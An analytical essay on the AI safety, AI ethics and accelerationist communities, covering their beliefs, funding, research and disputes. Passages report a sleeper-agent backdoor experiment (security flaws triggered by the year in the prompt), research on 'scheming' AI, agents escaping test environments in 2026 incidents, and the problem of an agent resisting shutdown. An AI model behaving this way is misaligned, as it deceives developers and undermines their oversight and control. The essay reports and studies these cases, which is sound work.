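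Others made the subject more respectable. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and published the book *Superintelligence* in 2014. His best-known thought experiment, from 2003, describes an AI told to make paperclips that converts everything it can reach, including people, into paperclips. In 2016 Stuart Russell opened a centre for safety research at Berkeley. Effective altruists supplied money and career advice, partly because extinction looked like the most important problem to work on by longtermist calculations. Even so, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told the publication Transformer that until recently most academics considered the field "very fringe".

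The field is still small but growing quickly. Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, including about 600 on technical research, compared with about 400 people in total in 2022. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is now almost as low as Harvard's.

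### How the community reproduces its beliefs

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, treat the people brought together by effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk as a single "epistemic community" with common values and its own ways of producing knowledge. They describe qualitatively how this community recruits people and maintains its shared beliefs through four channels: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

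One account begins with an imagined computer science student who wonders about the ethics of AI. The student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and chooses a career in reducing AI risk. Later, while building language models at a technology company, the student reads safety papers on the same forums and realises that one community has shaped most of these decisions. The story illustrates how beliefs can spread, but selection also plays a part, since the student was looking for like-minded people from the start.

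Forecasters put numbers and dates on these beliefs. In 2019 Joe Carlsmith joined Worldview Investigations, a new team at Open Philanthropy that he later led. Carlsmith (2025) recalls in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that the team's purpose was to investigate and document the main beliefs behind the organisation's choice of causes. One early summary of these was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". The team wrote long reports on when powerful AI might arrive, how quickly it would then improve, how far it might speed up economic growth, and whether it would seek power. The beliefs were already guiding the organisation's priorities when the team began examining them, before much of the supporting research existed.

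Researchers write papers that turn the community's concerns into technical problems, and funders offer prizes for work on them. Some prizes have rewarded disagreement. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for an argument that would greatly change its estimates of AI risk, in either direction. The fund closed that November when FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind it, went bankrupt. Paying critics is a good way to find mistakes, but the people being criticized would have chosen the winners.

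Ahmed and colleagues argue that these channels reinforce one another. This is plausible, since a forecast of imminent AGI gives a reader a reason to seek career advice, and the adviser can then recommend the forums and their papers. But the researchers deliberately leave out most discussion of other communities, and other young fields have also had mailing lists, mentors and prizes. Without a comparison, it's hard to tell whether AI safety depends on them more than other young fields do. People who read *Superintelligence*, found it unconvincing and went back to their work leave few traces in the community's forums, so a study of the forums can't show how often the arguments fail to persuade.

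Carlsmith's account of his team partly answers the charge of circularity. The team wanted a thoughtful reader who distrusted Open Philanthropy's staff and advisers to be able to follow its reasoning and either be persuaded or show where it went wrong. It modeled its reports on the detailed analyses of malaria nets published by the charity evaluator GiveWell. Outsiders can check such reports in a way they can't check a shared intuition, though Carlsmith says the team knew that most of its potential readers would not engage in that depth.

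One LessWrong reader complained that the paper by Ahmed and colleagues had a hard-to-read introduction and that its main point was hard to find. Others in the AI safety community have criticized the community itself. *Now What? Why Field Builders Need More Skin in the Game* mocks the "classic EA pyramid scheme argument" that anyone who recruits two people has doubled their impact. If everybody followed it, nobody would be left to do the research. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked people in the field what mistakes the community had made. They didn't agree on an answer, but some thought it had been too insular, relied too much on theoretical arguments, or been wrong to support the leading AI companies.

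### From theories of agents to experiments on language models

In the early 2010s, no AI system resembled the superintelligence that researchers at MIRI feared, so they studied idealised agents mathematically. They asked, for example, how an agent should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't had time to prove, and how it could trust a successor cleverer than itself.

Another of their problems was how to design an agent that lets people switch it off. Suppose the agent chooses whatever has the highest expected value, and it values finishing its task at 10 and being switched off at 0. It will try to stop anyone from reaching the switch. If its designers raise the value of being switched off to 12, it will try to get itself switched off. If they make the two values equal, it won't resist, but it also has no reason to keep the switch working. The difficulty comes from the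 structure of the agent's choice, so a researcher can study it without a computer.

Most technical safety research now consists of experiments on language models. Evan Hubinger's career spans both the earlier, theoretical period and the current one. At MIRI in 2019, he and several colleagues argued that training could produce a system that had its own goal and behaved well during training to keep its developers from changing that goal. By 2024 he was at Anthropic, where he led a team that trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior, particularly in the largest models. The experiment showed that such training may not work if similar behavior arises unintentionally, though it did not show that this happens.

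Hubinger's work changed much more than his beliefs did. When he joined Anthropic, he wrote that the move did not reflect "any particular substantive change in my beliefs about AI safety" and that he would continue to do theoretical research (Hubinger, *Why I'm joining Anthropic*). He said his basic reason was that "things are heating up". So the new systems both gave him something to experiment on and made the danger seem closer.

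MIRI responded to the same systems differently. Its leaders concluded that technical research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and by 2024 their priority was persuading governments and the public to halt development. Language models had made experiments possible, and MIRI would probably have turned to experiments too if the available systems alone had determined the agenda. Whether people thought experiments were worth doing depended on how hard they believed the problem was.

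The field's agenda could also have shifted without anyone changing their mind. By McAleese's figures, the field nearly tripled in three years, so many of today's experimenters never worked on theories of agents. People trained in machine learning would bring its methods with them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini notice a related tension in how the field describes itself. Its members still tend to define their goal as preventing catastrophes from future systems, but they increasingly present AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, which deals with all kinds of failures in all kinds of systems.

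Companies had their own reasons to welcome the change. *A rocket interpretability analogy* argues that commercial incentives steer idealistic researchers toward safety work that also improves products. Research on making models obedient is one example, since customers want obedient models too. The essay questions whether researchers would stay as enthusiastic if they saw their work as building tools that companies would use to reach dangerous systems sooner. Commercial incentives may explain why some lines of safety research have more staff than others, but they can't explain why people worried about AI in the first place.

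### The charge of insularity

The community's beliefs about timing also affect how it checks its work. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects AGI within two years may think, "We can't be standing around writing." Even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, said that three months at the frontier are like three years elsewhere. Many researchers therefore publish on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. Even professional alignment researchers must win the trust of existing members before they can join the Alignment Forum.

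Krueger heard other reasons when he asked researchers outside universities why they didn't submit papers to the main machine-learning conferences. They said that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to write them. Only the last reason has much to do with short timelines.

Critics mainly worry that a small, close group will mistake agreement for truth. Many members live in London or the San Francisco Bay Area and share funders, offices and sometimes homes. Academic specialists in language processing complain that newcomers from the safety community who study interpretability, or what happens inside a neural network, don't engage with existing literature and so reinvent old methods. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls the enthusiasm for one branch of interpretability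 "misguided" and blames the tastes of Anthropic's leaders and sympathetic grant-makers.

A more serious example concerns "scheming", in which an AI secretly works against its developers. In a 2025 paper that Transformer quotes, several researchers compared studies of scheming with the ape-language research of the 1970s, when scientists read too much into chimpanzees' signs. They observed that a small, overlapping group of authors, most of whom already expected AGI soon, had written most of the alarming papers. Such researchers may be inclined to interpret ambiguous behaviour as rebellion. If so, their worldview affects which experiments they run and when they consider a result convincing, as well as how they interpret what they find.

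The incidents of 2026 weaken the comparison with apes, because agents broke out of test environments and into real companies without any researcher staging it. The worry about bias remains, since LeCun and Bengio still disagree about what caused the incidents. Outside reviewers would help, but peer review in machine learning is in poor condition, and overworked reviewers increasingly hand the job to ChatGPT. The community is also isolated partly because most academics dismissed the subject for so long. Its critics are hard to separate from the community itself, since the publication Transformer gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

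Insularity also affects how outsiders hear the community. A reader of Transformer commented that researchers who mostly talk to one another have never learned to make their case to the public, and rely instead on abstract calculations about billions of future lives.

### Whether to work at the leading companies

Although the AI safety community is close and has shared beliefs, its members have disagreed for years about the companies building the most advanced AI. In 2023 Oliver Habryka of Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, complained that Anthropic's plan came down to "we are the good guys". He added that he could judge the character of its leaders only slightly better than that of FTX's leaders, and that without trust in them the company was just another competitor in an arms race (Matuschak, *Anthropic*, 2023). *Several promising software engineers have asked me* always answers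 "No" to engineers asking whether to work at any frontier company, arguing that whatever a company's interest in alignment, its main output is research that brings superhuman machines closer.

The dispute became public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and left the industry after three years of research there and at OpenAI. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake. He said Anthropic's staff understood it well but were "locked in a race to get there first".

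Hubinger, who now leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that people there believe AI could kill everyone, and he put the probability above 10% within the next decade. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) also quotes him as saying that Anthropic is "trying its best" but does not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to get one. He considers the risk from current systems low, according to *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026). His figure for extinction is close to the AI Impacts median for loss of control, but his estimate is much more alarming because the AI Impacts question set no deadline.

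A month later, Bengio asked researchers who put safety first to leave such companies. He accepts that staff have information and resources that outsiders lack, and says he isn't judging those who stay. But he thinks safety work inside the companies does too little to slow the race, partly because it sometimes conflicts with making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the arguments that America must beat China and that each company must beat its less responsible rivals, since no country or company is ready to build such systems safely. He offers LawZero as an alternative, and reports that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work.

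Carlsmith makes the fullest case for joining an AI company. He left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025 to help write the document that describes how its model, Claude, should behave. Like Hubinger, he gives a double-digit probability of catastrophe. He also thinks that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone, and that the benefits of superintelligence do not currently justify building it. He thinks the only viable justification is that somebody else will build it anyway.

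He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because a frontier company can show others how to test for danger, share evidence of it and support regulation. He isn't sure of this and doesn't consider it decisive. A person can do useful safety work at a company that is harmful overall, so he mainly asks what difference his own work would make. His reply to people who would rather campaign for a halt is that a pause only provides more time, which somebody has to use to learn how to make AI safe.

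Carlsmith takes other objections more seriously than many defenders of the companies do:

- Anthropic already employs a large share of safety researchers, which encourages groupthink and leaves other organisations short of people. He admits that by joining he makes this worse.
- An employer can restrict what its staff say. He negotiated an agreement under which he needs approval only for public writing about his own work there.
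- Colleagues, pay and shares could gradually change his views. He intends to keep in touch with people who disagree and to live so that he can afford to leave, but expects some risk to remain.

These precautions are sensible, but they rely on the judgment of someone whose judgment may be changing. Bengio has reason to doubt that they would be enough, given his own years of motivated reasoning, though he has his own interest in the matter as a recruiter for LawZero. Benton, whom Hubinger managed at Anthropic, points out that Hubinger has worked on these dangers for almost a decade, since long before language models made anyone rich. His fear therefore did not come from money, though money could still make staying easier to justify.

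Suppose, using invented numbers, that the race carries a 20% risk of catastrophe with a careful company in it and 22% without, and that a global pause would cut the risk to 5%. If dropping out creates a probability *q* of a pause, the risk becomes 22 − 17*q* percent, so dropping out is better only if *q* is greater than 2/17, or about 12%. Two people who accept all the risk figures will still disagree if one thinks that dropping out would shock governments into action and the other thinks that rivals would simply carry on.

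*AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge in public attention to AI risk after Coxon resigned, though calls for a slowdown from the heads of AI companies also contributed. But people can also press for restraint without leaving. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter asking for ways to slow automated AI development. Samuel Marks, another team leader at Anthropic, explained in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, which suggests that one company quitting would not change what the others do.

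Benton, who left Anthropic for METR, thinks that even keeping AI progress at its present pace could help. But he thinks companies that agreed to do so might break competition law, and that politicians won't act while only the companies can see what their newest systems do. He therefore considers independent inspection the most urgent task. His risk estimate resembles Hubinger's, but the two disagree about which obstacle to remove first.

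*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) traces opinions of the company to beliefs about how hard alignment is. People who think care and competent engineering will be enough view Anthropic favorably, while those who think the problem goes well beyond that consider the outlook grim whoever is in charge. This explains much of the dispute, but not why Carlsmith joined Anthropic. He considers the best available plan "nowhere near good enough", since it amounts to getting lucky or getting AIs to solve the problem. He joined anyway because he expects others to build superintelligence if Anthropic doesn't.

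All these people chose to spend their careers on the same danger because they shared a worldview, but that worldview doesn't settle whether a careful competitor makes the race safer, or whether it is wrong to take part in something that may kill everyone even if one's own contribution helps. The first question depends on how companies and governments behave, and the second is moral, so learning more about superintelligence would not settle either. Carlsmith allows that a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race unilaterally, and he wishes he were more confident that it would. Bengio thinks the heads of the companies already behave as if they had no choice.

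## How the AI ethics community turned commitments to justice into the study of present harms

Most of the people who built the AI ethics community began with software that courts, police forces and employers had already bought, and asked who suffered from its mistakes. They could therefore count the harms they cared about, unlike early safety researchers such as Yudkowsky and his readers, who worried about a machine that did not yet exist.

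### Three commitments and their sources

Members of this community generally hold that technology carries the values of its makers. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) aims to "challenge perceptions of neutrality and universal benefit". Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and a leading figure in the community, applies this idea to training data. In Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026), she says that the internet "represents hegemonic views" and that Wikipedia is "overwhelmingly Western and male". The idea comes largely from science and technology studies, a field that examines how societies shape their tools. Langdon Winner argued in a well-known 1980 essay that a machine's design can determine who holds power over whom, whatever its users intend.

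Many also believe that people harmed by a technology know things about it that its makers don't. This is a version of standpoint theory, which the philosopher Sandra Harding and other feminist thinkers developed from the 1980s. It holds that what people notice depends on their place in society. People who benefit from an arrangement have little reason to question it, while those it harms have to understand both their own lives and the rules that others set for them. Harding concluded that researchers should choose their questions by starting from the lives of those harmed. She called the result "strong objectivity" because it exposes assumptions that a comfortable research community would never notice. She did not think that oppressed people are automatically right. The theory is more convincing about which questions to ask than about which answers are true, since people harmed by the same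 system often disagree about it.

The remaining commitment is to put documented harm ahead of conjecture. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna stated this in the title of a 2023 article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. American civil-rights law offers a model for documenting harm. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled that an employer could break the law by using a test that shut out Black applicants and had nothing to do with the job, even if nobody meant to discriminate. After that, a plaintiff could begin a case by counting outcomes for each group.

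Together these commitments favour the study of harms that people have already suffered, because testimony and counting can reveal only those. An unprecedented catastrophe has no victims to interview, so someone who relies on these methods will find little evidence for it, whether or not it is likely.

### Counting errors by group

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS, software that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would commit another crime. Its reporters obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. Among those who did not, COMPAS had labelled 44.9% of Black defendants as higher-risk but only 23.5% of white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the label was about equally reliable for both groups. Among defendants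 labelled higher-risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants faced new charges.

Both sides' figures were correct. Several researchers soon proved that if two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score cannot be equally reliable for both and also make each kind of error at the same rate in both. Suppose that in each group, a score labels 60% of future reoffenders high-risk, and 60% of the people it labels high-risk go on to reoffend.

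| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 |
| People labelled high-risk | 500 | 300 |
| Of these, people who reoffend | 300 (60%) | 180 (60%) |
| People labelled high-risk among those who don't reoffend | 200 of 500 (40%) | 120 of 700 (17%) |

In general, if *b* is the share of a group who reoffend, *v* the share of high-risk labels that prove correct and *c* the share of reoffenders whom the score catches, the false-alarm rate is

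*b* / (1 − *b*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × *c*.

If *v* and *c* are equal for both groups, the group with the higher *b* must have more false alarms. A judge may care most about whether the label is reliable, while a defendant who will never reoffend cares about the chance of getting it anyway. More data cannot settle whose concern should take priority. New charges also depend on what the police did as well as what defendants did. If officers watch Black neighbourhoods more closely, *b* will be too high for the people who live there.

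Joy Buolamwini's research began when, as a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, she found that face-detection software did not register her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. In *Gender Shades* (2018), she and Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They used 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, sorted by skin type and gender. IBM's program was wrong about 12.1% of all the faces, 20.3% of the women and 22.4% of the darker-skinned people. Its error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.3% for lighter-skinned men.

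The decision to combine gender and skin type came from legal theory. In 1989, Kimberlé Crenshaw wrote about Black women who sued General Motors and lost because the court considered sex and race discrimination separately, and the company had hired white women and Black men. The same reasoning applies to Buolamwini and Gebru's table. Anyone who looked only at gender or only at skin type would have put IBM's worst error rate at 22%.

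In this case the researchers' commitments led them to ask a question that others had missed, but did not determine the answer, which anyone could check by running the same photographs through the same programs. The study also had practical results. When Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test in August 2018, the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17.0% at IBM. At Amazon and Kairos, which the original study had not covered, it was 31.4% and 22.5%. This was not a randomized experiment, but publicity is the most likely reason for the difference.

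### Conferences, and a break with Google

*Gender Shades* appeared at the first meeting of what is now the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). A similar conference on AI, ethics and society, AIES, began the same year. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared all 937 FAccT papers and 833 AIES papers published by July 2025 with 1,780 papers on AI safety. The ethics papers dealt more with injustice and tangible harm, and the safety papers more with anticipated risks from AI's growing capabilities. Both sets raised concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. The comparison is uneven because AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had to select the safety papers, largely from organisations already known for such work.

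In 2020 Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led Google's ethical AI team. With Bender and others, they wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, about the risks of ever-larger language models. The paper argues that the environmental harms of training such models fall mostly on the people who benefit least from them. It also argues that text scraped from the internet over-represents those who already dominate it, that the resulting datasets are too large for anyone to check properly, and that readers are likely to assume fluent sentences come from a mind. It describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" without reference to meaning, and so calls it a "stochastic parrot" (stochastic means governed by chance).

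Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or take its employees' names off it, and said the paper ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru set conditions for staying. In December Google told her it accepted her resignation, but she says it fired her. Google dismissed Mitchell two months later. FAccT published the paper in March 2021.

Gebru then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, which takes no direction from technology companies. In the interview *Timnit Gebru* (Satyanarayana, 2026), she calls her field "corporate-driven and sloppy" and says that research money should not come from corporations or the military. She was studying bias well before the dispute, so losing her job did not create her agenda, but it very likely strengthened her distrust of research that companies pay for. A researcher's career can thus shape their commitments as well as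 be guided by them, much as Bengio believes his career once shaped his beliefs.

### What influential papers value

Audits can show that one product is biased, but Birhane and colleagues wanted to know what machine-learning research as a whole rewards. They took the 100 most-cited papers from the leading conferences NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, and read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each. They recorded any quality that a sentence presented as desirable. They started with a short list of ethical principles and user rights, tried it on ten papers, and added new values as they found them. They coded more than 3,500 sentences and ended with 59 values.

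Performance appeared in 96% of the 100 papers, generalisation in 89%, building on past work in 88%, quantitative evidence in 85%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. No paper mentioned justice, autonomy or respect for persons. Most (68%) mentioned no societal need, and only 4% made a rigorous case that the work would meet one. One paper discussed possible negative effects, another mentioned them in passing, and the other 98 didn't mention them. The share of papers with at least one corporate author rose from 24% in the earlier years to 55% in the later ones.

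When two people coded the same paper, they agreed 87% of the time, but a score that corrects for chance agreement was only 0.45, where 1 is perfect. That is too low to trust small differences between values, but it casts little doubt on a contrast as large as 96% versus zero. The age of the papers is a greater limitation. In 2020 NeurIPS began asking authors to state the broader impact of their work, so the near-total lack of discussion of harm has probably ended there.

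Birhane and colleagues also argue that these technical-sounding values favour people who already have power. Papers nearly always measure performance as the average over all test cases. Suppose darker-skinned women make up 5% of the faces in a test and a program is wrong about 34.7% of them. Those errors lower its overall accuracy by only 1.7 percentage points, so a program can score well overall while failing one group badly. They make a similar argument about efficiency. Most papers praised it, but only 15% of those did so because a method needed few resources. More often, they praised it because it made it possible to train larger models, which helps whoever owns the most computers.

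The argument about averages is the stronger of the two. A cheaper method can help a small university as well as a large company, and readers can't tell from a paper's text which of them gained more. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), Birhane's doctoral thesis, places the work in a tradition that runs from Kuhn's five criteria to the philosopher Helen Longino, who argued that such criteria can be political. The thesis adds that critics in this tradition had often left out accuracy. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) makes a related argument about whole families of methods, using deep learning as its example. Norton's objection to Kuhn applies here too, since accurate predictions are a sign of truth whatever anyone's politics. But the truth doesn't determine which errors researchers should average together, so that choice depends on their values.

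### Does fear of extinction crowd out other concerns?

The ethics community's best-known objection to the safety community is the distraction argument. As Roytburg and Miller define it, a focus on unlikely catastrophes takes talent, money and attention away from harms that marginalised people already suffer, and delays justice until speculative dangers have passed. Before ChatGPT was released, interviewees in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) already feared that vivid stories about superintelligence would draw attention from more pressing matters. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (2024) applies the argument to the global South, and criticises rich countries for trying to minimise future suffering while ignoring actual suffering. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, applies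 it to data centres and the use of AI in war.

For years, people on both sides made claims about whether one concern about AI displaces another, but they did not test them. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read no headlines. All participants then rated various outcomes of AI.

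The headlines about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not reliably reduce concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. In the first experiment, people came to think AI slightly more capable of causing such harms. The only sign that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms came in the second experiment, where ratings of the severity of those harms fell by 0.42 points out of ten. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the many hypotheses tested (p = 0.051). The third and largest experiment found no such fall.

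This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias. It is weaker evidence about the effects of years of coverage, or about editors, legislators and foundations, who can't give every harm more attention or money at once, as participants could with their ratings. Participants also rated the impact of existential risks, if they came about, as roughly equal to that of immediate ones. Since extinction would be worse than biased hiring on almost any view, they were probably not taking the question literally, which casts doubt on the ratings of seriousness.

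There is less evidence about money and policy. Public attention to extinction rose sharply in spring 2023. That August the Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League about $443,000 a year for three years, up from $114,000 a year under its 2021 grant. The foundation's support for Gebru's institute rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs alongside catastrophic dangers. The British government's AI Safety Summit the following month fits the distraction argument better, because three of its four discussions of risk were about catastrophic misuse or loss of control. None of this shows what would have happened without the alarm. Ethics groups might have received even more money, or general public worry about AI might have helped everyone who works on it.

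The evidence rules out a collapse in support for work on present harms in those first months. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a reply from the safety side, goes further and advises readers to assume that claims of distraction are generally false. One set of experiments on public opinion can't support such a broad rule. But the reply makes a fair point about bias. Hoes referred dismissively to "sci-fi doom" when she announced the findings, so she had no obvious wish to help the safety community.

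*Big bang, low bar* (2024) answers a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. It relies on the rule that worse dangers justify action at lower probabilities. An ethics researcher can accept that rule and still think extinction is too unlikely to justify action. Much of the dispute over whether extinction risk distracts from present harms is about that probability. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary will regard any money spent on it as wasted, even if nobody else loses funding.

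Some safety advocates may come to rely on messages about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that talk of lost jobs, relationships and mental health raises concern about AI more effectively than talk of extinction. Several of the researchers work for groups that campaign on AI, and concern expressed in a survey may not lead to political action. But if they are right, each camp could benefit from the other's messages.

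Gebru's own charge is partly different. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she says that company heads present faulty products as superintelligent and lobby for "self-policing" so that existing laws won't make them liable. She calls this "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. To test this, researchers would need to compare what companies say in public with what they ask lawmakers for. Experiments on newspaper readers cannot test it. Even if she is right about the lobbying, companies can profit from a fear they didn't invent, and many people who have that fear want far stricter rules than the companies do.

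### Can engineers build justice?

Safety researchers, in turn, object that a call for justice or inclusion may be right and still give an engineer nothing specific to change in a model. Roytburg and Miller call this the scoping argument. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe a cruder form, in which critics dismiss ethics research as "non-technical" and irrelevant to humanity's long-term future.

The field's founding studies are a fairly good answer to the complaint that fairness is too vague to guide engineering. An error rate for darker-skinned women is a specific engineering target, and three companies lowered theirs within months. The complaint does have force in the COMPAS dispute, where researchers defined several ideals of fairness exactly and then proved that they conflict. An engineer can build a score that meets either side's standard, but someone else has to choose the standard, and they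 can't do that from the instruction to "be fair" alone.

Many in the ethics community would say this proves their point, because the public should make the choice, not engineers. Some also doubt that improving the program is the right goal. A face-recognition system that works equally well on everyone can also track everyone, and the best remedy may be not to build it. That recommendation is clear, but no engineer inside a company can carry it out alone. Safety researchers who want a halt to superintelligence can't carry that out alone either, so the complaint applies to part of their agenda too.

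### Doubts about AGI

Several leading figures in the ethics community doubt that AGI is coming or that the term means anything, and their position has a theoretical basis. In 2020 Bender and her fellow linguist Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text learns the form of language but not its meaning. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages. It can keep up small talk. But if an islander being attacked by a bear asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus fails because it has never encountered the things the words refer to.

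The argument combines a claim about meaning with a prediction about behaviour, and the prediction has proved largely wrong. Bender and Koller wrote that completing "Three plus five equals" was beyond any pure language model. That same year, OpenAI released GPT-3, which was trained only to predict text and could add two-digit numbers almost perfectly after seeing a few examples. AI has since solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. The claim about meaning can still be defended, since one can always say that a system produces correct proofs without understanding them. But it then no longer predicts what the system will be unable to do, which is what matters for estimating risk.

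Bender has not changed her position. *The AI Con*, her 2025 book with Hanna, presents much of the talk about AI as hype that serves those who sell it. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) writes that the term "AI" does not refer to any coherent set of technologies that exists or soon will. She may well be right about so loose a term, but the systems people use it for could still be powerful. Bender's *Media* lists an Italian article that she and Hanna published in March 2026, whose title says that ChatGPT seems intelligent without really being so.

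Others defend the "stochastic parrot" metaphor more narrowly. Mitchell (2026), in *No, "AI" is not a Stochastic Parrot*, says it was meant to expose "an error in logic": people associate fluent language with intelligence, so they conclude that a fluent model must be intelligent. This is a sound warning about chatbots, but it doesn't address people who now judge AI by the work it completes rather than how well it talks. In *On Flocks*, the critic Eryk Salvaggio gives a more practical reason for avoiding the phrase, complaining that it brings "a hundred AI bros telling you it's not how it works" and that other metaphors are available.

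Gebru's doubts rest more on scientific standards. She told Satyanarayana in June 2026 that her field neglects basic practices, such as keeping test data separate from training data. This is a good reason to distrust many test scores, because a model that has already seen the answers will look more capable than it is. But the objection doesn't apply when a model solves an open problem, since nobody had an answer for it to memorise. In October she still described the companies' products as "faulty, unreliable systems". Products can be both unreliable and very capable, and a system that solves hard problems but sometimes breaks its instructions may be more dangerous than one that does neither.

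Little of the ethics agenda depends on these doubts. Biased software harms people whether or not AGI is near, and more capable AI would give its owners more power and put more jobs at risk. The doubts have more effect on what the community leaves out. Someone who sees AI agents as defective products will want the companies to pay for the damage. That is a sensible remedy for the incidents of 2026, whatever caused them, but it works less well for a disaster large enough to bankrupt the company or leave no one able to sue.

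## How the accelerationists argue from progress to speed

Accelerationists think the safety and ethics communities both fear the wrong thing. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) lists both "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the names for a sixty-year "demoralization campaign" against technology. He thinks the real danger is slowing AI down, which would cause deaths that AI could have prevented. He calls those deaths "a form of murder".

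People reach accelerationism from at least three starting points. Effective accelerationism (e/acc), which began online in 2022, draws on physics. Andreessen draws on economic history and free markets. A few eminent AI researchers hold an older view, that AI may rightly take humanity's place. Andreessen insists that machines will always work for people, so he hopes for a very different future than these researchers do, but none of them want fear to slow AI down.

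### The argument from thermodynamics

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google, co-founded e/acc under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. The movement's name plays on effective altruism. An early statement of its reasoning, by Beff Jezos, in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, goes roughly as follows:

1. Matter that receives energy from outside tends to rearrange itself so that it captures and disperses more energy. The physicist Jeremy England calls this dissipative adaptation.
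2. Living things disperse energy well, and many copies disperse more than one, so physics favours replication and evolution.
3. Intelligence speeds this up, because it helps organisms find new resources.
4. Companies, states and markets are larger organisms that do the same, which makes capitalism "a form of intelligence".
5. People should therefore help the process along and follow the "will of the universe".

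The first step draws on real physics but overstates it. Under the fluctuation theorem that the notes cite, a process that produces an amount σ of entropy (a measure of how far energy has dispersed) is *e*^σ times as likely as the same process running backwards. If σ is 10, in the theorem's units, the forward process is about 22,000 times as likely. This helps explain why eggs break and never reassemble. But the theorem compares a process only with its own reverse, so it can't rank different processes. A can of petrol would release far more energy than a burning candle, but it can sit for years if nothing ignites it. England's own formula for comparing two outcomes includes a term for how easily matter can reach each one, so a future that uses more energy is not automatically more likely.

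Dispersing energy doesn't require intelligence, either. The Sun disperses about 20 trillion times as much energy as human civilisation uses. The notes deal with this by changing the goal partway through. At first, matter captures energy and converts it to entropy, but in the passage about the will of the universe, civilisations convert it to "utility". Utility is not a physical quantity, so that word adds a value judgment to the argument.

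The last step of the argument moves from what happens to what people ought to do. One reader of the notes objected with a story about a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but declines because the universe wills that her body return its nutrients to the ecosystem. Nobody would accept that reasoning from a doctor, even if the doctor described the nitrogen cycle accurately.

Defenders of e/acc often answer that fighting the universe is pointless. If they mean that acceleration will happen anyway, it doesn't need anyone's help. They may instead mean that a society that slows down will lose to one that doesn't. This argument about competition is serious, and many people who fear AI accept it, but it doesn't depend on thermodynamics and doesn't show that the winner's future would be good.

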